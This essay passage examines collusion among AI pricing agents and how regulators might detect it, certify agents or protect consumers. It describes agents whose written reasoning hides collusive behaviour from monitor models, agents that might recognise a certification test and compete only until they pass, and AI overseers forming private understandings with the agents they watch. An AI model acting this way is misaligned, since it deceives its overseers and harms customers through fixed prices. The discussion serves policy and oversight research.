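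An agent's written reasoning can be poor evidence of what it is doing. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity while it reasoned, which made it compete or collude more strongly. Its share of a cartel's extra profit ranged from 1 to 78 percent, but another model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. A panel of seven models also failed to spot the change. Firms don't normally alter their agents this way, so the result shows that an agent's reasoning can fail to reflect its behaviour, but not how often this happens.

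Regulators could avoid the question of intent by judging behaviour alone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) mentions a proposal for a statistical audit of the data that pricing algorithms collect, to check whether the algorithms are plausibly not colluding. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) lists a 2018 proposal by Harrington to prohibit certain pricing algorithms. Both approaches require somebody to decide what competitive behaviour looks like, and new uses of AI may have no good example to compare with.

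The same behaviour can also be partly useful. When the two firms in the earlier example each stopped making the product that the other made more cheaply, they gained slightly more than their customers lost. Fining them for specialising would protect the customers, but also keep each firm making something its competitor could make for less. To decide whether to allow the arrangement, an overseer has to know prices and production costs, as well as how closely the agents' choices match.

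### Changing the market and the overseers

Market design can make collusion unattractive without anyone having to detect it. Idowu and colleagues cite a study of French mobile phone companies by Bourreau and colleagues. Before 2012, the three existing companies avoided offering low-cost brands, which would have taken customers from their main ones. When Free Mobile entered the market, the three launched cheap brands to compete with it.

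Designers of markets for AI agents can likewise bring in new agents, hide competitors' prices, delay results or change the names that agents see. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, collusion weakened when only one agent had full price data, which gives some support for hiding information. Hiding prices does less against copies of an agent that start from the same number. Changing names makes repeat offenders harder to punish, unless the overseer keeps a private record of each agent's identity. These restrictions can also interfere with useful work, as Drexler's limits on communication can.

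Governance measures protect the independence of overseers. Regulators rotate their staff so that nobody gets too close to the companies they inspect, and some construction projects have independent monitors watch the evaluation of bids. For AI systems, Idowu and colleagues recommend separating the people who run the agents from those who oversee them, replacing AI overseers regularly, testing agents at small scale first and letting people shut them down. Clearing an AI overseer's memory can end a private understanding with the agents it oversees, but replacing the overseer with another copy of itself won't correct a mistake that both copies make.

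People can't review everything either. Suppose agents make a million deals a day, and 100 of them are collusive. A detector that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce about 10,000 alerts, of which fewer than one in 100 would be real. Checking them at two minutes each would take about 42 people working eight-hour days.

### Certifying agents before they trade

Because intent is hard to establish, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that firms prove an agent competes before they let it make market decisions. Testers would measure the agent's prices and profits in simulated markets, against copies of itself and against other agents with known strategies. They would keep the tests off the internet and change them often. A certificate would cover only a fixed set of instructions and lapse if the firm changed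 them or trained the agent further.

The researchers give some evidence that an agent could pass. When they altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity to favour competition, its average price fell to 1.49, very close to the competitive price. The method also worked with three firms, but less well when only some of the agents were altered.

They also answer several objections, including that simulated markets are too simple to show what would happen in real ones. They reply that real markets also have features that help firms collude, such as predictable demand and a stable group of competitors. In their tests, random changes in demand of up to 50 percent didn't reduce collusion, but they didn't test the arrival of new competitors. The objection also applies to the certificate, because if simulations are a poor guide to real markets, passing a simulated test is weak evidence that an agent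 will compete.

Others may think it unfair to forbid software from matching prices when people may legally do so. The researchers answer that the law tolerates this in people only because it is difficult and hard to prove. The pricing experiments partly support this, since copies of Claude matched prices much more easily than groups of students did.

The researchers also doubt that existing law is enough, because courts look for evidence of an agreement and high prices can have innocent causes. They don't expect competition between AI developers to solve the problem either, since firms will want whichever agent earns them more. But undercutting sometimes earns more than colluding, as it did for Lee's DeepSeek firms.

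An agent might also detect the test and compete only until it has passed, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only under test conditions. The researchers suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test, because its written reasoning may not reveal this.

A larger practical problem is that an agent's behaviour depends on its competitors. Four firms choosing from ten certified models could end up with 715 different combinations, and Lee found that agents competed in some mixtures but came close to a full cartel in others. Approving only a few models would simplify testing, but more competitors would then use copies of the same model. Small firms would also find it harder to afford the testing.

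### Protecting people without rivals

All these measures are meant to keep rivals from cooperating. Governments could also protect people in ways that would work even if the rivals cooperated.

One measure is to make firms that use AI agents pay for the harm they cause, whether or not anyone intended it. In the earlier cartel example, the firms gain 16 and their customers lose 24, so collusion earns the firms nothing if customers can recover at least two-thirds of their losses on average. But a court would have to work out what the competitive price would have been, and if it guessed too low, it would punish firms that did nothing wrong. Firms might then avoid useful agents for fear of being sued.

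A price cap protects customers directly. With a cap of 3, even a perfect cartel in that example would sell 7 units, and consumer surplus would be 24.5 instead of 8. But if the cost of each unit rises from 2 to 4 and the cap stays at 3, nobody will make the product. The cartel would also have a reason to bribe the regulator, because raising the cap from 3 to 6 would increase its yearly profit from 7 to 16.

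Chica and colleagues describe a similar risk with minimum pay rules. When Minneapolis required Uber and Lyft to pay drivers at least the city's minimum wage, both companies announced plans to leave, though this can also be a bargaining tactic. Chica and colleagues prefer giving passengers better alternatives, such as safer public transport and electric bicycles. In their simulations, better alternatives reduced the collusion score from at least 0.55 to about 0.3. But taxpayers would have to fund many of these alternatives, and some products have no obvious substitute.

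Governments can also require that humans keep the roles in which a refusal matters most, such as judging a case or carrying out an arrest. In the earlier example of an illegal order, keeping 44 human officials instead of 10 would cut the chance that nobody refuses from 35 percent to about 1 percent, if each decides independently. The state would have to pay all 44 and wait for them to act on lawful orders as well. The officials would also need time to understand what they were approving, since a person who signs off on thousands of AI decisions a day will probably stop reading them.
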